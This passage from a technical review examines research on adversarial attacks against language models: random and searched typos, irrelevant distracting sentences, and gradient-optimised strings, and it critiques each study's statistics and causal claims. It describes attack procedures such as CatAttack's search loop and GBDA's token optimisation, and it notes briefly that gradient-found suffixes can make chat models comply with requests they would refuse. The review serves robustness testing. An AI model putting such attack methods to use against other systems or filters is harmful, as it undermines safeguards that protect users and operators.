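Llama-3.1-70B scored 88.3% with one character per token and 10.0% with an invisible character inserted after each one. Every letter was present and in order both times, and the invisible characters caused nearly all of the loss in performance.

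The paper argues that models recover the words from this noise implicitly, in their internal processing, rather than by working out the rule "skip every second character" and applying it. As one piece of evidence, with one invisible character per letter, adding longer and longer background text that didn't help with the problem lowered Qwen3-30B's score from 43.4% to 37.0%, 28.9% and finally 5.2%. A rule should work as well on a long text as on a short one. The model's internal vectors for the noisy text also drifted further from those for the clean text as the text went on, though the paper shows this for only one problem.

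This makes implicit recovery likely but doesn't rule out the alternative, since a model that applied a rule with occasional mistakes would also do worse on longer texts. The result also doesn't apply straightforwardly to typos. The same background sentences raised accuracy from 48.2% to around 60% with four typos in 30% of the words. They lowered it from 40.7% to about 1% when every word was shuffled, which contradicts the paper's statement that longer texts did no harm in that case.

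Models can also recover the text by writing out a clean copy first. With one invisible character per letter, asking for this copy raised Qwen3-30B's score in thinking mode from 57.5% to 72.8%. Llama-3.1-70B's score rose from 10.0% to 16.2%, and to 50.8% when the prompt also included a worked example. With the example, Llama copied about half of the problems correctly. It solved 80% of those, compared with 22% of the problems it miscopied. The instruction also told the model that the text contained meaningless invisible characters, so some of the gain may come from that hint rather than the copying.

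To trace a wrong answer, the tester can run the problem again and ask the model to copy it out as well as solve it. If the copy is wrong at the misspelt word, the failure probably began with reading. If the copy is right but the solution is still wrong, the tester should look at the later steps. Asking for a copy can itself prevent the failure, so the copy is only a clue to what happened in the original run.

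### Keyboard slips, swaps and filler words

In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (August 2026), Zhu, Zhang and colleagues propose, more specifically, that the fragments of a misspelt word draw the model's attention away from the rest of the question. They compare three kinds of random noise: neighbouring-key errors ("keyboard noise"), swaps of adjacent characters, and filler such as "um" or "you know", which leaves the other words intact.

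They tested four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on GSM8K and three other benchmarks, which cover yes/no questions about a passage (BoolQ), physical common sense and choosing how a text continues. Each test used 1,000 examples and three random seeds. (They also ran smaller tests on closed models, with broadly similar results.) With noise in 10% of the words, the GSM8K scores were:

| Model | Clean | Keyboard noise | Swaps | Filler |
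|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 84.5% | 70.6% | 56.9% | 84.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.4% | 72.9% | 58.6% | 80.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.8% | 51.8% | 42.0% | 70.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 39.7% | 27.6% | 20.1% | 37.8% |

Filler has almost no effect, so the slight increase in prompt length isn't the problem. The swap column is harder to interpret because a swap can turn 48 into 84. Zhu and colleagues describe their changes as preserving the meaning, but they didn't protect numbers. In a sample of 237 answers that were correct on the clean text, swaps led to wrong answers in 77% of the cases where they hit a numeral and 33% of the rest. Some of the answers marked wrong must be correct answers to a changed question. This may be why swaps do more harm than keyboard noise on GSM8K but slightly less on BoolQ.

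### Is diverted attention a cause?

In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, attention moves information between tokens. At each token, each of the model's many attention heads spreads a total weight of 1 over that token and the ones before it, then takes a weighted average of the information they hold. Zhu and colleagues define the diversion ratio as the share of this weight that goes to corrupted tokens. With 10% keyboard noise, it ranged from 7.7% in Llama-3.1-8B to 24.1% in Qwen3.5-9B. With filler, it stayed below 2.5%. Some of this weight would have gone to the same words even if they had been spelt correctly. In a check for a later experiment, misspelt words received 12.1% of the attention, compared with 7.9% when they were spelt correctly.

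Attention does shift, but much of the evidence that this shift causes wrong answers is only correlational. Across 4,160 cases, an increase of one standard deviation in token fragmentation was associated with 1.93 times the odds of failure, and the same increase in diverted attention with 1.26 times the odds. However, the cases mix typo rates from 5% to 30%, and a question with more typos has more fragments, more diverted attention and more lost letters. The analysis controls for the number of added tokens but not for the typo rate.

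A controlled comparison on 500 GSM8K questions was meant to isolate the effect of fragmentation. Llama-3.1-8B scored 64.2% with keyboard noise and 66.2% with harmless padding of the same length, a difference of ten questions. It scored higher with swaps (68.2%) than with padding, even though swaps broke up the tokens just as much as keyboard noise did. Keyboard noise at this rate lowered the model's score by about 5 points here, 18 in the main results and 38 in another of the paper's GSM8K experiments. Different samples and prompts may explain some of the spread, but a two-point gap is weak evidence for a causal claim when the total effect varies so much.

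A test on the larger Llama-3.3-70B is evidence that fragmentation alone doesn't explain the wrong answers. Errors like those scanning software makes when it confuses similar characters added 0.154 new tokens per original token in GSM8K, about three times as many as swaps did (0.048). Yet the model scored 93% with scanning errors and 79% with swaps, compared with 95% on clean text. Zhu and colleagues suggest that scanning errors produce pieces the model has seen before. That's possible, but swaps could also have lowered the score by altering numbers in the problems.

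The paper's strongest evidence comes from changing the model's internal processing. The experimenters ran each question with and without swaps. During the run with swaps, they replaced the attention scores with those from the clean run, replaced the token vectors with those of the correct words, or did both. The table gives the share of lost accuracy that each change recovered. A negative number means accuracy fell further.

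| Restored from the clean run | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | −41% | −25% | −59% | −164% |
| Word vectors only | 56% | 25% | −27% | 21% |
| Both | 71% | 54% | 45% | −50% |

Each figure is based on 100 questions, and Qwen3.5-9B had lost only 14 points to begin with, so its percentages are very uncertain. Of the results for word vectors alone, only Llama's is clearly different from zero.

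Putting the diverted attention back made performance worse, when it should have helped if diverted attention were an independent cause of failure. In a separate experiment, forcing the model to attend less to unusual tokens lowered accuracy on GSM8K by up to 31 points, which suggests that the model needs these fragments to work out the intended word. Zhu and colleagues conclude that attention and content are coupled, so correct attention helps only if the words it lands on are intact. Their results support this, but some of the harm could come from the overwriting itself, because attention scores from one run may not suit the content of another, even when typos aren't the reason the two differ. Overwriting the scores between two different token splits of correctly spelt text would test for that.

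A simpler experiment is more convincing about where typos do harm. The experimenters took arithmetic problems that contain an irrelevant sentence and swapped letters either in that sentence or in an equal length of relevant text. Accuracy fell 2.5 points with typos in the irrelevant text and 21.0 points with typos in the relevant text, although attention shifted to the damaged words in both cases. The experimenters varied only the location of the typos, so the result is evidence that location caused the difference in accuracy. When a model fails a question, the first thing to check is therefore whether a typo damaged information that the answer needs and the rest of the text doesn't repeat.

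### Neurons and heads that respond to typos

Tsuji and colleagues looked for the parts of a model that handle misspelt words. They gave Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models a dictionary definition, such as "a young swan", and asked for the word ("cygnet"). They kept only the definitions for which the model gave the correct word, then inserted a random letter or digit into the word in the definition that mattered most to the answer.

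Between its attention steps, a transformer computes a large set of numbers for each token, and researchers call each of these a neuron. To separate the typo from the split, the experimenters measured each neuron's average activity *s* on three versions of the text: clean, misspelt, and correctly spelt but cut into as many tokens as the misspelt one. A neuron's typo score is

$$\Delta_n = s_n^{\text{typo}} - \max\left(s_n^{\text{clean}},\, s_n^{\text{split}}\right)$$

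so a neuron that merely reacts to an unusual split scores about zero. They called the top 0.5% "typo neurons". In Gemma 2 many of these are in the early layers, which other research associates with joining tokens into words. In the Llama and Qwen models many are in the late layers. All the models also have them in the middle layers, where processing draws on the wider context.

To see whether the neurons do anything, they set their output to zero and compared the result with switching off the same number at random:

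| Model | Text | Nothing off | Random neurons off | Typo neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | clean | 100% | 98% | 84% |
| | one typo | 86% | 87% | 73% |
| Gemma 2 9B | clean | 100% | 99% | 93% |
| | one typo | 93% | 96% | 90% |
| Gemma 2 27B | clean | 100% | 98% | 96% |
| | one typo | 95% | 94% | 91% |

Switching off the typo neurons lowers accuracy on misspelt text, but it lowers accuracy on clean text by at least as much in all three models. These neurons therefore seem to help process words in general, and the models seem to rely on them more when words are misspelt. Tsuji and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that their method can't distinguish neurons that repair a typo from neurons disrupted by it.

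The evidence for "typo heads" is weaker. The attention heads that changed most with a typo spread their weight more evenly over the text. This needn't conflict with the diversion results, because a more even spread can also give more weight to fragments that would otherwise get little. Switching off the typo heads did more harm than switching off random heads in the smallest Gemma, but less in the two larger ones. In the 27-billion-parameter model, accuracy on clean text fell to 35% when 1.5% of the heads were removed at random, compared with 69% when the typo heads were removed. Each experiment was run only once, so the random selection could have included a few essential heads by chance.

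### What the searched typos have in common

All of these experiments used random typos, even when the experimenters chose which word to alter. Gan and colleagues offer some evidence from an attack that selects typos by search. Nouns made up 48.9% of the words it edited.

The percentage of edited words that are nouns doesn't show whether models depend on nouns unless we know what share of all the words in the questions are nouns. The attack targets nouns barely more often than chance if that share is 45%, but much more often if it is 25%. The attack's most common edit, adding a space, is more suggestive. If only about one dictionary entry in eight is a space, the search would have to favour spaces for them to be the most common edit. A space inside a word can leave every letter in place, but it also marks the start of a new word, which the cuts in correctly spelt text did not.

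Gan and colleagues also show an attention map for one question. When "much" becomes "muxh", attention moves off the word, and they take this as a sign of how the typo disrupts the reasoning. The explanation is reasonable, since "much" is plausibly important in a question that begins "how much". But one map is weak evidence, because Mistral-7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so every question produces 1,024 attention maps, and some of them will change strikingly whenever the input changes. The result also conflicts with the diversion study, where misspelt words gain attention.

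The diversion study has its own example, in which keyboard noise diverts 67% of Llama-3.1-8B's attention to fragments and the answer changes from 14 to 4. The model averaged 7.7% at that noise level, so the example is far from typical, even considering that it covers only four of the layers where diversion is strongest.

An attention map needs a comparison to count as evidence. If "muxh" leads to a wrong answer, a tester could look for another permitted typo in "much", such as "muvh", that leaves the answer correct. If attention shifts away from the word equally with both typos, the shift didn't cause the wrong answer.

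## Typos compared with distracting text and gradient-optimised strings

A model can fail on a question even when every word is spelt correctly. Suppose Maria uses an $8 bar of soap every two months and wants to know what a year's supply will cost. The answer is $48. A typo test might change "soap" to "soal". A test with distracting text leaves the problem unchanged and adds a readable but irrelevant sentence, such as "Maria's neighbour buys shampoo every 10 months."

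A gradient-optimised string is text in which an optimiser has picked the tokens so as to change the model's output, whether or not the result reads like human writing. In one published example, the headline "Turkey a step closer to Brussels" becomes "Turkey a step closer to Uber", and later in the story "accession talks" becomes "accessrage negotiations". A classifier then labels the story as business instead of world news.

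### Irrelevant sentences in arithmetic problems

The soap problem comes from GSM-IC, a test that Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, built from 100 GSM8K problems. They put one irrelevant sentence just before the question and varied three things about it:

- its topic, which is either close to the problem's or unrelated to it;
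- the person it mentions, who is either linked to a character ("Jeanne's neighbor") or a stranger ("Ada");
- its number, which is either within a factor of ten of a number in the problem or its solution, or outside that range.

The combinations gave 58,052 versions. Shi and colleagues checked by hand that the sentences were acceptable English and didn't affect the answers. They then tested a sample of 4,000 versions, an average of 40 per problem, on two OpenAI models from the GPT-3 family. Those models are long obsolete, so the pattern in the results matters more than the scores. For one of them, code-davinci-002, the results were:

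| Prompting method | Clean problems | Average with a distractor | Problems solved in every version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps, no worked example | 44.0% | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Steps, one worked example | 95.0% | 72.4% | 6.0% |
| Python program | 83.0% | 54.4% | 5.0% |
| Subproblems first | 94.0% | 77.5% | 18.0% |
| Steps, majority vote of 20 answers | 96.0% | 88.1% | 30.0% |
| Subproblems first, majority vote of 20 answers | 99.0% | 93.4% | 45.0% |

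The last two columns show the average case and the worst case over the same list of distracting sentences. With one worked example in the prompt, the model solved 72.4% of the problems that had a distracting sentence added, but only six of the 100 original problems were solved with every sentence on the list. Shi and colleagues found this without an attack algorithm, because the list was short enough to try in full.

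Distraction probably did not cause all of the fall from 95%. Shi and colleagues kept only problems that at least one prompting method had solved, and the same prompt scored about 60% on a broader set of GSM8K problems. The model may therefore have only barely solved some of the 95%, so that any change of wording would have made it fail. A control with a harmless change of wording would measure this effect.

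The breakdown by type of added sentence is better evidence, since every version contains one. The model scored 80.7% when the sentence was off topic and 63.1% when it was on topic. Mentioning a character's relative or neighbour instead of a stranger lowered the score from 76.6% to 68.3%. The size of the number made less difference, with scores of 74.6% and 70.2%.

Telling the model to "feel free to ignore irrelevant information" raised the average score from 72.4% to 77.8%, and the share of problems solved in every version from 6% to 15%. A worked example that contained a distractor helped about as much. More worked examples without distractors raised the score on ordinary GSM8K problems but slightly lowered it on problems with distractors that took more than two steps.

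A person wouldn't write some of the added sentences. In one problem, Claire is 18 and Jessica is 24, and the added sentence says that 20 years ago Claire's father was three times Jessica's age. He would have been 12 then, and 14 when Claire was born. The sentence doesn't change Jessica's age, but a careful reader might pause over it. The templates also allow a shoe size of 1,000.

### Distractors for reasoning models

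Reasoning models are trained to work through a long series of steps before they answer, which might help them notice that a sentence is irrelevant. To test this, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, searched for sentences that could be added to any maths problem and cause errors. In their attack, CatAttack, GPT-4o receives a problem, its correct answer and the failed attempts so far, then proposes text to put before or after the problem. DeepSeek V3, which is weaker and cheaper than the intended target, tries to solve the altered problem, and another model marks its answer. This loop runs up to 20 times per problem and doesn't use gradients.

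V3 had solved 1,618 of 2,000 clean problems, and the search found edits that made it fail 574 of them. DeepSeek R1, the reasoning model that was the real target, got 114 of those 574 wrong. When Rajeev and colleagues read the edited problems that R1 had failed, they found that only 60% kept their original meaning, and that R1's answer was actually wrong in about 80% of those. So about 55 of the 114 failures were genuine. GPT-4o had made the edits under instructions not to change the problem's meaning or numbers, so such instructions can't replace a check by readers.

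They then tested three of the added sentences, each on 225 new problems. The table gives each model's error rate as a multiple of its rate on clean problems, which was 1.5% for R1 and about 2.8% for R1-Distill, a smaller model trained on R1's outputs.

| Added sentence | R1 | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|
| "Remember, always save at least 20% of your earnings for future investments." | 1.7 | 1.94 |
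| "Interesting fact: cats sleep for most of their lives." | 1.0 | 1.24 |
| "Could the answer possibly be around 175?" | 2.0 | 1.24 |
| Any of the three | 3.0 | 2.83 |

According to the abstract of this March 2025 version, the sentence about cats more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer. But in the table, the sentence has no effect on R1 and only a small effect on the distilled model.

The paper's headline figure, a threefold increase in errors, comes from the last row, which has the best-of-many problem. That row counts a problem as a failure if any of three sentences leads to a wrong answer, but the baseline is the error rate for a single attempt at the clean problem. If R1 fails 1.5% of the time by chance, at least one of three independent attempts at the clean problem will fail 1 − 0.985³ = 4.4% of the time, and the reported figure is 4.5%. For the distilled model, the same calculation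 gives about 8.2%, and the reported figure is 8.0%. Real errors cluster on hard problems, so three clean attempts would probably produce fewer failures than this, and the sentences may well do some harm. The figures for single sentences are fairer evidence, but doubling an error rate of 1.5% adds only three or four failures in 225 problems.

Rajeev and colleagues also found that the added sentences often made answers longer. Answers were more than 1.5 times their original length in 28.0% of cases for R1 and 26.4% for OpenAI's o1. Answer length also varies when the problem is unchanged, so these percentages should be compared with repeated runs on the original problems.

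*How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives testers more control over distractors than earlier work by generating each problem from a graph of the quantities involved and inserting distractors at chosen places in the graph. It reports that irrelevant context affects both which reasoning path a model takes and how accurately it does the arithmetic. *Toward Automated Robustness Evaluation of Mathematical Reasoning* (Hou, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses a program to rewrite a problem over several rounds, checking that its meaning stays the same, until the model under test fails. This adapts the test to each model, as a typo search does, but it may reword the problem instead of just adding to it.

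Extra context can also help. In *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B's top choices for continuing "In Argentina, people speak the language of" were words such as "love" and "football". When a sentence before the prompt said that the main language of Russia is Russian, the top choices included "Spanish". The paper also reports that unrelated or random context slightly lowered the score of the right word in all but one of the models tested. These results seem to conflict with Shi and colleagues' finding that on-topic sentences were the most harmful, but a related sentence about languages shows what kind of answer to give, whereas one in an arithmetic problem supplies a number that the model might use by mistake.

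### How a gradient can choose the text

*HotFlip* attacks a classifier that receives each character as a row of zeros with a single 1, whose position identifies the character. The gradient includes a slope for every entry in the row, including the zeros. Replacing character *a* with character *b* switches one entry off and another on, so the estimated rise in the loss is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x^{(a)}}$$

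If the slopes at the end of "mood" were 0.3 for "d" and 1.5 for "P" (invented numbers), the estimated rise from changing "mood" to "mooP" would be 1.5 − 0.3 = 1.2. The attack compares this estimate for every position and character without running the classifier on each edited text. In a real example, changing "mood" to "mooP" switched the label of a story about Soweto's centenary from world news (57% confidence) to science and technology (95%).

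The attack could change up to 10% of a text's characters, and it fooled the classifier on more than 90% of the texts, even when success required the classifier to be 90% confident in the wrong label. Crowd workers sorted the edited stories almost as accurately as the clean ones, with a median accuracy of 85.7% compared with 87.5%.

The same calculation works for whole words, but then the attack can turn "good" into "bad", which should change the label of a film review. *HotFlip* therefore allows a swap only if the two words have similar vectors and the same part of speech, and it excludes very common words. Under these rules, the search found only 41 examples with one or two swaps, 2% of the reviews that the classifier had labelled correctly.

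Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, avoid choosing tokens one at a time. Their method, GBDA, adjusts the probability of every vocabulary token at every position:

1. Give each position a probability for every token in the vocabulary, starting with nearly all of it on the original token.
2. Feed the classifier an average of the token vectors, weighted by these probabilities. Some random noise makes each average resemble a single token.
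3. Change the probabilities in the direction that the gradient indicates, and repeat for 100 rounds.
4. Draw real tokens from the final probabilities until one of the resulting texts fools the classifier.

The averages make the method possible, because the probability of a token can change slightly even though a token can't. With 50 positions and a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, the search adjusts 1.5 million numbers at once. It minimises the sum

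$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{classifier}} + \lambda_1 \,\mathcal{L}_{\text{fluency}} + \lambda_2 \,(1 - \text{similarity})$$

The first term reaches zero when the classifier is wrong by a chosen margin. The fluency term is large when a language model assigns the text low probability, and the similarity term is large when the text's meaning is far from the original. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much fluency and similarity count.

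The "Uber" version of the Turkey story comes from a run without the fluency term. When the term is included, the text has no broken words, but the European Commission becomes the "eurozone Union" and the accession talks are with Barcelona. A fluent sentence can still mean something quite different from the original.

Because the search works on tokens, it can also produce a sequence that the tokeniser would never create. Guo and colleagues give the example of "jui" followed by "cy", where the tokeniser would split "juicy" into "juic" and "y". They found such mismatches in about 2% of tokens. They measured accuracy after tokenising the text again, and any test of this kind should also tokenise again before measuring accuracy. A typo search that edits the text and then runs the tokeniser avoids this problem.

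*TextGrad* (2022) is another gradient-driven attack on classifiers. Abad Rocamora and colleagues describe it as a more efficient variant of GBDA, intended for training as well as testing. People have also used gradients to find suffixes that make chat models comply with requests they would normally refuse. These suffixes often look like gibberish, and they serve a different purpose from attacks that make a model get an ordinary question wrong.

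### Using a gradient doesn't make an attack a string attack

Gan and colleagues' Adversarial Typo Attack uses gradients only to choose which words to edit, unlike attacks that use them to optimise a string. Whatever the gradient, it can't replace "year" with "Uber", because its mistake dictionary has no entry for that.

The kinds of test differ in what text the search may produce, not in the search method. *HotFlip* relies more on gradients than Gan and colleagues do, yet its character version produces misspellings. CatAttack searches for distracting sentences without a gradient, but a search that used gradients to choose from a list of such sentences would still test distraction.

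CWBA, the attack described in *Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2022), falls between typos and optimised strings. It uses gradients to find the most vulnerable words, splits them into smaller tokens and optimises replacements for those tokens. Limits on appearance and length keep the number of changed characters low. The output is misspelt words, but CWBA does not require the errors to be ones a typist could plausibly have made. A tester should classify an attack like this by its outputs.

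### Plausibility, meaning and filtering

| | Adversarial typo | Distracting text | Gradient-optimised string |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | a few characters | an added sentence; the original stays whole | any tokens that the search may replace or add |
| Is the right answer preserved? | usually, but not if the typo hits a number or creates another real word | yes, if the sentence adds no relevant fact | often not, when it replaces words |
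| Would an honest user write it? | yes, if there are few typos and they are common ones | often, though not with every template | rarely |
| How easy is it to filter? | a spell checker catches most, but may restore the wrong word | hard, because the filter has to judge relevance | easy if it is gibberish, harder if the search rewards fluency |
| What does a failure teach? | the model didn't cope with a damaged word | the model used or was thrown off by something it should ignore | some input near this one causes a failure |

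The entries on meaning describe tendencies. As with typos, only a check with readers can settle whether a particular edit keeps the meaning. In one of Guo and colleagues' examples, the model had to decide whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. The original pair says that pesticide levels shouldn't exceed official limits "where available", and that no limit exists. GBDA changed "no assigned value" to "varying assigned value", and the model switched from "contradiction" to "entailment". The edited sentence no longer denies that limits exist, so the new answer is at least defensible.

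The results in the filtering row depend on whether the attacker knows about the filter. A natural filter for gibberish rejects any text to which a language model assigns very low probability. The fluency term in GBDA measures the same thing, so an attacker can make the search avoid text that the filter would reject, though this restricts the search and may make it less successful. Typos also make text less probable, but a filter strict enough to stop them would reject many honest users' questions.

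### Charmer against token-level attacks

Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested character and token attacks on the same BERT model and the same film-review sentences, a benchmark called SST-2:

| Attack | Level | Success | Character edits | Similarity | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charmer | characters | 100% | 1.47 | 0.90 | 1.27 |
| TextFooler | words | 95.16% | 17.17 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
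| TextGrad | tokens | 94.04% | 21.61 | 0.75 | 19.94 |
| GBDA | tokens | 83.37% | 12.20 | 0.85 | 9.32 |
| CWBA | characters | 72.92% | 8.55 | 0.53 | 33.81 |

Charmer succeeded more often than TextGrad with about a fifteenth of the character edits. Counting characters penalises word swaps, though, since changing "good" to "terrific" takes eight edits. Success rates don't have this bias, but they don't measure whether the attack preserved the text's meaning. TextGrad's developers found that 56.5% of their edits changed the meaning. If the same share applied here, only about 41% of TextGrad's attempts would be valid successes, but this is a guess, because the 56.5% may come from other texts.

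The comparison also depends on how well the experimenters tuned the rival attacks. Guo and colleagues report that GBDA cut BERT's accuracy on a set of news stories from 95.1% to 2.5%, while Abad Rocamora and colleagues report a success rate of only 42.09% for GBDA on news stories from the same source. Abad Rocamora and colleagues used the rival attacks' default settings, whereas Guo and colleagues tuned the weight on similarity using separate data. The default settings probably weakened the attack, because they produced edited texts that were closer to the originals (0.93 against 0.82). GBDA might therefore also do better on the film reviews with tuning.

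Charmer's edits include punctuation, so its success rate isn't a success rate for keyboard typos. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues made Charmer obey the Pruthi–Jones constraints, it still succeeded on 96.65% of the film reviews, with 1.86 edits on average. The constraints allow letters from anywhere on the keyboard, but the result shows that Charmer's high success rate doesn't depend on stray symbols or on changes to the first or last letters of words.

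A similar comparison on Llama 2-Chat 7B left out the gradient-based attacks. The fast version of Charmer fooled the model on 95.47% of the film reviews with an average of 2.55 edits, while TextFooler fooled it on 85.79% with an average of 20.91. None of these experiments involved a model that writes out its reasoning, so they don't show which kind of attack would do the most harm on GSM8K.

### How much a failure explains

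Undoing edits one at a time shows a tester which typo caused a failure, but often not why. *HotFlip* offers a partial explanation for its character-based model by listing the words whose internal vectors are closest to a misspelling's. The neighbours of "loral", a misspelling of "local", include "moral" and "coral" but not "local", so the model seems to have confused the word with similar-looking ones. These examples were hand-picked from cases where the original word was no longer among the five nearest neighbours, and they don't explain why the story's label changed.

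A distracting sentence can leave clearer traces. In the soap problem, the model that split the task into subproblems wrote that Maria buys a new bar every 10 months. The 10 comes from the sentence about her neighbour, so the mistake is easy to name. R1 did something similar with a triangle problem whose answer is 61. After the question "Could the answer possibly be around 175?", its solution ran into contradictions, noted that the problem suggested an answer around 175, and settled on 175. (The added question is a false hint, though, and a student might follow it too.)

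The content of other distractors explains much less about the resulting errors. When the model solved the soap problem without splitting it up, it charged Maria for a bar every month and arrived at $96, an error with no obvious connection to 10 months or shampoo. The advice about saving 20% of one's earnings led R1 to drop a condition from a calculus problem, but R1's written solution never mentions savings.

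Optimised strings are usually the hardest to interpret. The search may change many tokens at once, and "accessrage" doesn't correspond to any mistake that a person would recognise. One exception is a fluent example from GBDA, in which the predicted category of a story about computer sales changed from science to business after "PC Market" became "PC Index" and "personal computers" became "personal consumers". A human editor might have made the same change, since the new words are business terms. Rajeev and colleagues also cite work suggesting that optimised suffixes can contain features that trigger particular kinds of response, so a string that looks random may still have a pattern that researchers can find.

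### When one of the alternatives is the better test

Distracting text is a better test than typos when a model has to find a few facts in a long document. Emails, medical notes and contracts all contain correctly spelt material that is irrelevant to a given question, and a model that can't tell what is relevant can still pass a typo test. Testers can also use documents that naturally contain distractions, as Shi and colleagues did with football reports from a reading test called DROP. In one question, the model must add the lengths of the shortest touchdown run and the longest touchdown pass, using a report that also describes field goals and a nine-yard fumble return. Their printed solution arguably makes the kind of mistake the test is meant to catch, because it counts the fumble return as a run.

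A distraction test should include human readers, because psychological research cited by Shi and colleagues shows that irrelevant information lowers the accuracy of some children and even adults. It also needs a control with harmless added text, and an ordinary sentence would match a distractor more closely than the filler words in Zhu and colleagues' experiments.

Gradient-optimised strings are the better choice when the attacker doesn't care how the text looks, such as a spammer trying to get past a filter. The attacker may not even need the filter's weights. Guo and colleagues optimised their texts against GPT-2 and then tried samples on BERT, whose accuracy on news stories fell from 95.1% to 8.8%, with about 107 tries per story. If a nonsensical text gets past a spam filter, the filter has failed as long as the text still delivers the spammer's message. The same kind of nonsense may make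 an arithmetic question impossible to answer.

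## Measuring the damage on old and current models

A tester who has chosen typos over distracting sentences or optimised strings must still decide how to run and score the attack. Published studies do this differently, so their figures are hard to compare even when the models are similar.

The tester can search for adversarial typos directly on the model under test or reuse typos found on another model. Reusing them only requires being able to send questions to the model under test. The typos can go in the question, which users write new each time, or in the instructions around it, which a developer writes once and can proofread.

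The measured damage can vary by chance in three ways. The model may answer the same text differently on another run, another run of the search may find different typos, and another sample of questions may be easier or harder. Repeating only one of these steps doesn't measure the variation from the other two.

### Direct and transferred attacks in 2024

Gan and colleagues tried both kinds of attack. The models they tested are now old, so the results are mainly of historical interest. They attacked four small models directly, then gave the typos they had found on Mistral-7B to five larger models. These are the GSM8K scores:

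| Model | Search ran on | Clean | 1 edit | 2 edits | 4 edits | 8 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | itself | 15.1% | 11.2% | 9.4% | 7.1% | 4.6% |
| Llama 2-7B | itself | 27.3% | 21.8% | 19.7% | 14.7% | 10.6% |
| Mistral-7B | itself | 43.7% | 38.6% | 35.4% | 27.1% | 19.2% |
| Gemma-7B | itself | 39.9% | 38.7% | 36.8% | 29.8% | 23.1% |
| Vicuna-13B | Mistral-7B | 33.4% | 32.4% | 30.8% | 26.2% | 24.3% |
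| Vicuna-33B | Mistral-7B | 38.2% | 35.3% | 32.6% | 26.4% | 22.5% |
| Mixtral-8×7B | Mistral-7B | 68.5% | 66.7% | 62.8% | 57.9% | 53.4% |
| ChatGPT | Mistral-7B | 72% | 68% | 66% | 62% | 58% |
| GPT-4 | Mistral-7B | 88% | 87% | 86% | 84% | 81% |

The damage from one edit can be a poor predictor of the damage from eight. With one edit, Mistral-7B lost 5.1 points and Gemma-7B lost only 1.2, but Gemma-7B lost 16.8 with eight. Larger models were not always more robust. With eight transferred edits, Vicuna-33B lost 15.7 points and Vicuna-13B lost 9.1.

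The paper also averages the scores over the four edit budgets, which gives Mistral-7B a loss of 13.6 points. That average depends on which budgets the experimenters chose, so the separate scores are more useful.

### Which score to report

The same results can rank the models in opposite orders. Here is the effect of eight edits on GSM8K, calculated in three ways:

| Model | Points lost | Net share of right answers lost | Increase in wrong answers |
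|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 24.5 | 56% | 44% |
| Mixtral-8×7B | 15.1 | 22% | 48% |
| ChatGPT | 14 | 19% | 50% |
| GPT-4 | 7 | 8% | 58% |

GPT-4 looks the most robust in the first two columns and the least robust in the last, because it made so few mistakes on the clean text. All of these measures are valid, but someone who runs a service may care most about the increase in wrong answers, while someone studying how typos affect a model will probably prefer the share of right answers lost. Printing the clean and attacked scores lets readers calculate the measure they need.

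Multiple-choice scores should also be compared with the 25% expected from blind guessing. On MMLU, eight edits lowered Llama 2-7B's score by only 7.6 points, from 35.1% to 27.5%, but that was about three-quarters of its margin over guessing. Gemma-2B fell from 34.1% to 22.6%, below the guessing score, possibly because the attack searches for refusals, which score nothing.

### The R²ATA benchmark

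Gan and colleagues saved the edited versions of GSM8K, BBH and MMLU questions as a benchmark called R²ATA, short for Reasoning Robustness to Adversarial Typo Attacks. With it, people can test a model without running a search or having access to its weights. They give the model the clean and edited questions and compare its scores at each edit budget.

R²ATA is easy to use and gives every model the same typos, but its edits need checking first. Gan and colleagues measured which words the attack edited most, adjusting for how many questions contain each word. For GSM8K, these words include "many", "each", "total" and "two". Changing "two" to "to" can remove a number that the answer depends on.

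### What 100 questions can show

Because of the cost, Gan and colleagues tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on only 100 questions per test set, with three runs each. GPT-4 scored 88 ± 0.5 on clean GSM8K questions and 81 ± 0.7 on questions with eight edits, where ± is the standard deviation over the three runs. These figures don't include uncertainty from the choice of questions. The runs almost certainly used the same questions, since scores from three separate samples of 100 would typically differ by three or four points.

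To estimate the missing uncertainty, a tester needs to know what happened to each question. Suppose that, out of *n* questions, the typos turn *b* right answers wrong and *c* wrong answers right. The fall in accuracy and its approximate standard error are

$$\text{fall} = \frac{b-c}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side. GPT-4's fall from 88 to 81 could mean that seven answers went wrong and none improved, in which case the interval is 2 to 12 points. It could also mean that twelve went wrong and five improved, and then the interval is −1 to 15 points. The attack success rate would be 8% in the first case and 14% in the second, although the accuracy scores are identical.

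GPT-4 also lost four points on each of the other two test sets, so the typos probably had some effect. The size of that effect is much less certain than "± 0.7" suggests. Rerunning the same questions wouldn't fix this, and halving the interval would take about four times as many questions.

### Charmer against Llama 2

The highest failure rates come from a direct search on classification tasks. Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran the fast version of Charmer on Llama 2-Chat 7B, another model that is now old. Besides the film reviews, they used QNLI, in which the model judges whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, and RTE, in which it judges whether one sentence follows from another. The table compares Charmer with DeepWordBug, which puts random typos in important words:

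| Task | Charmer: success | Charmer: edits | DeepWordBug: success | DeepWordBug: edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
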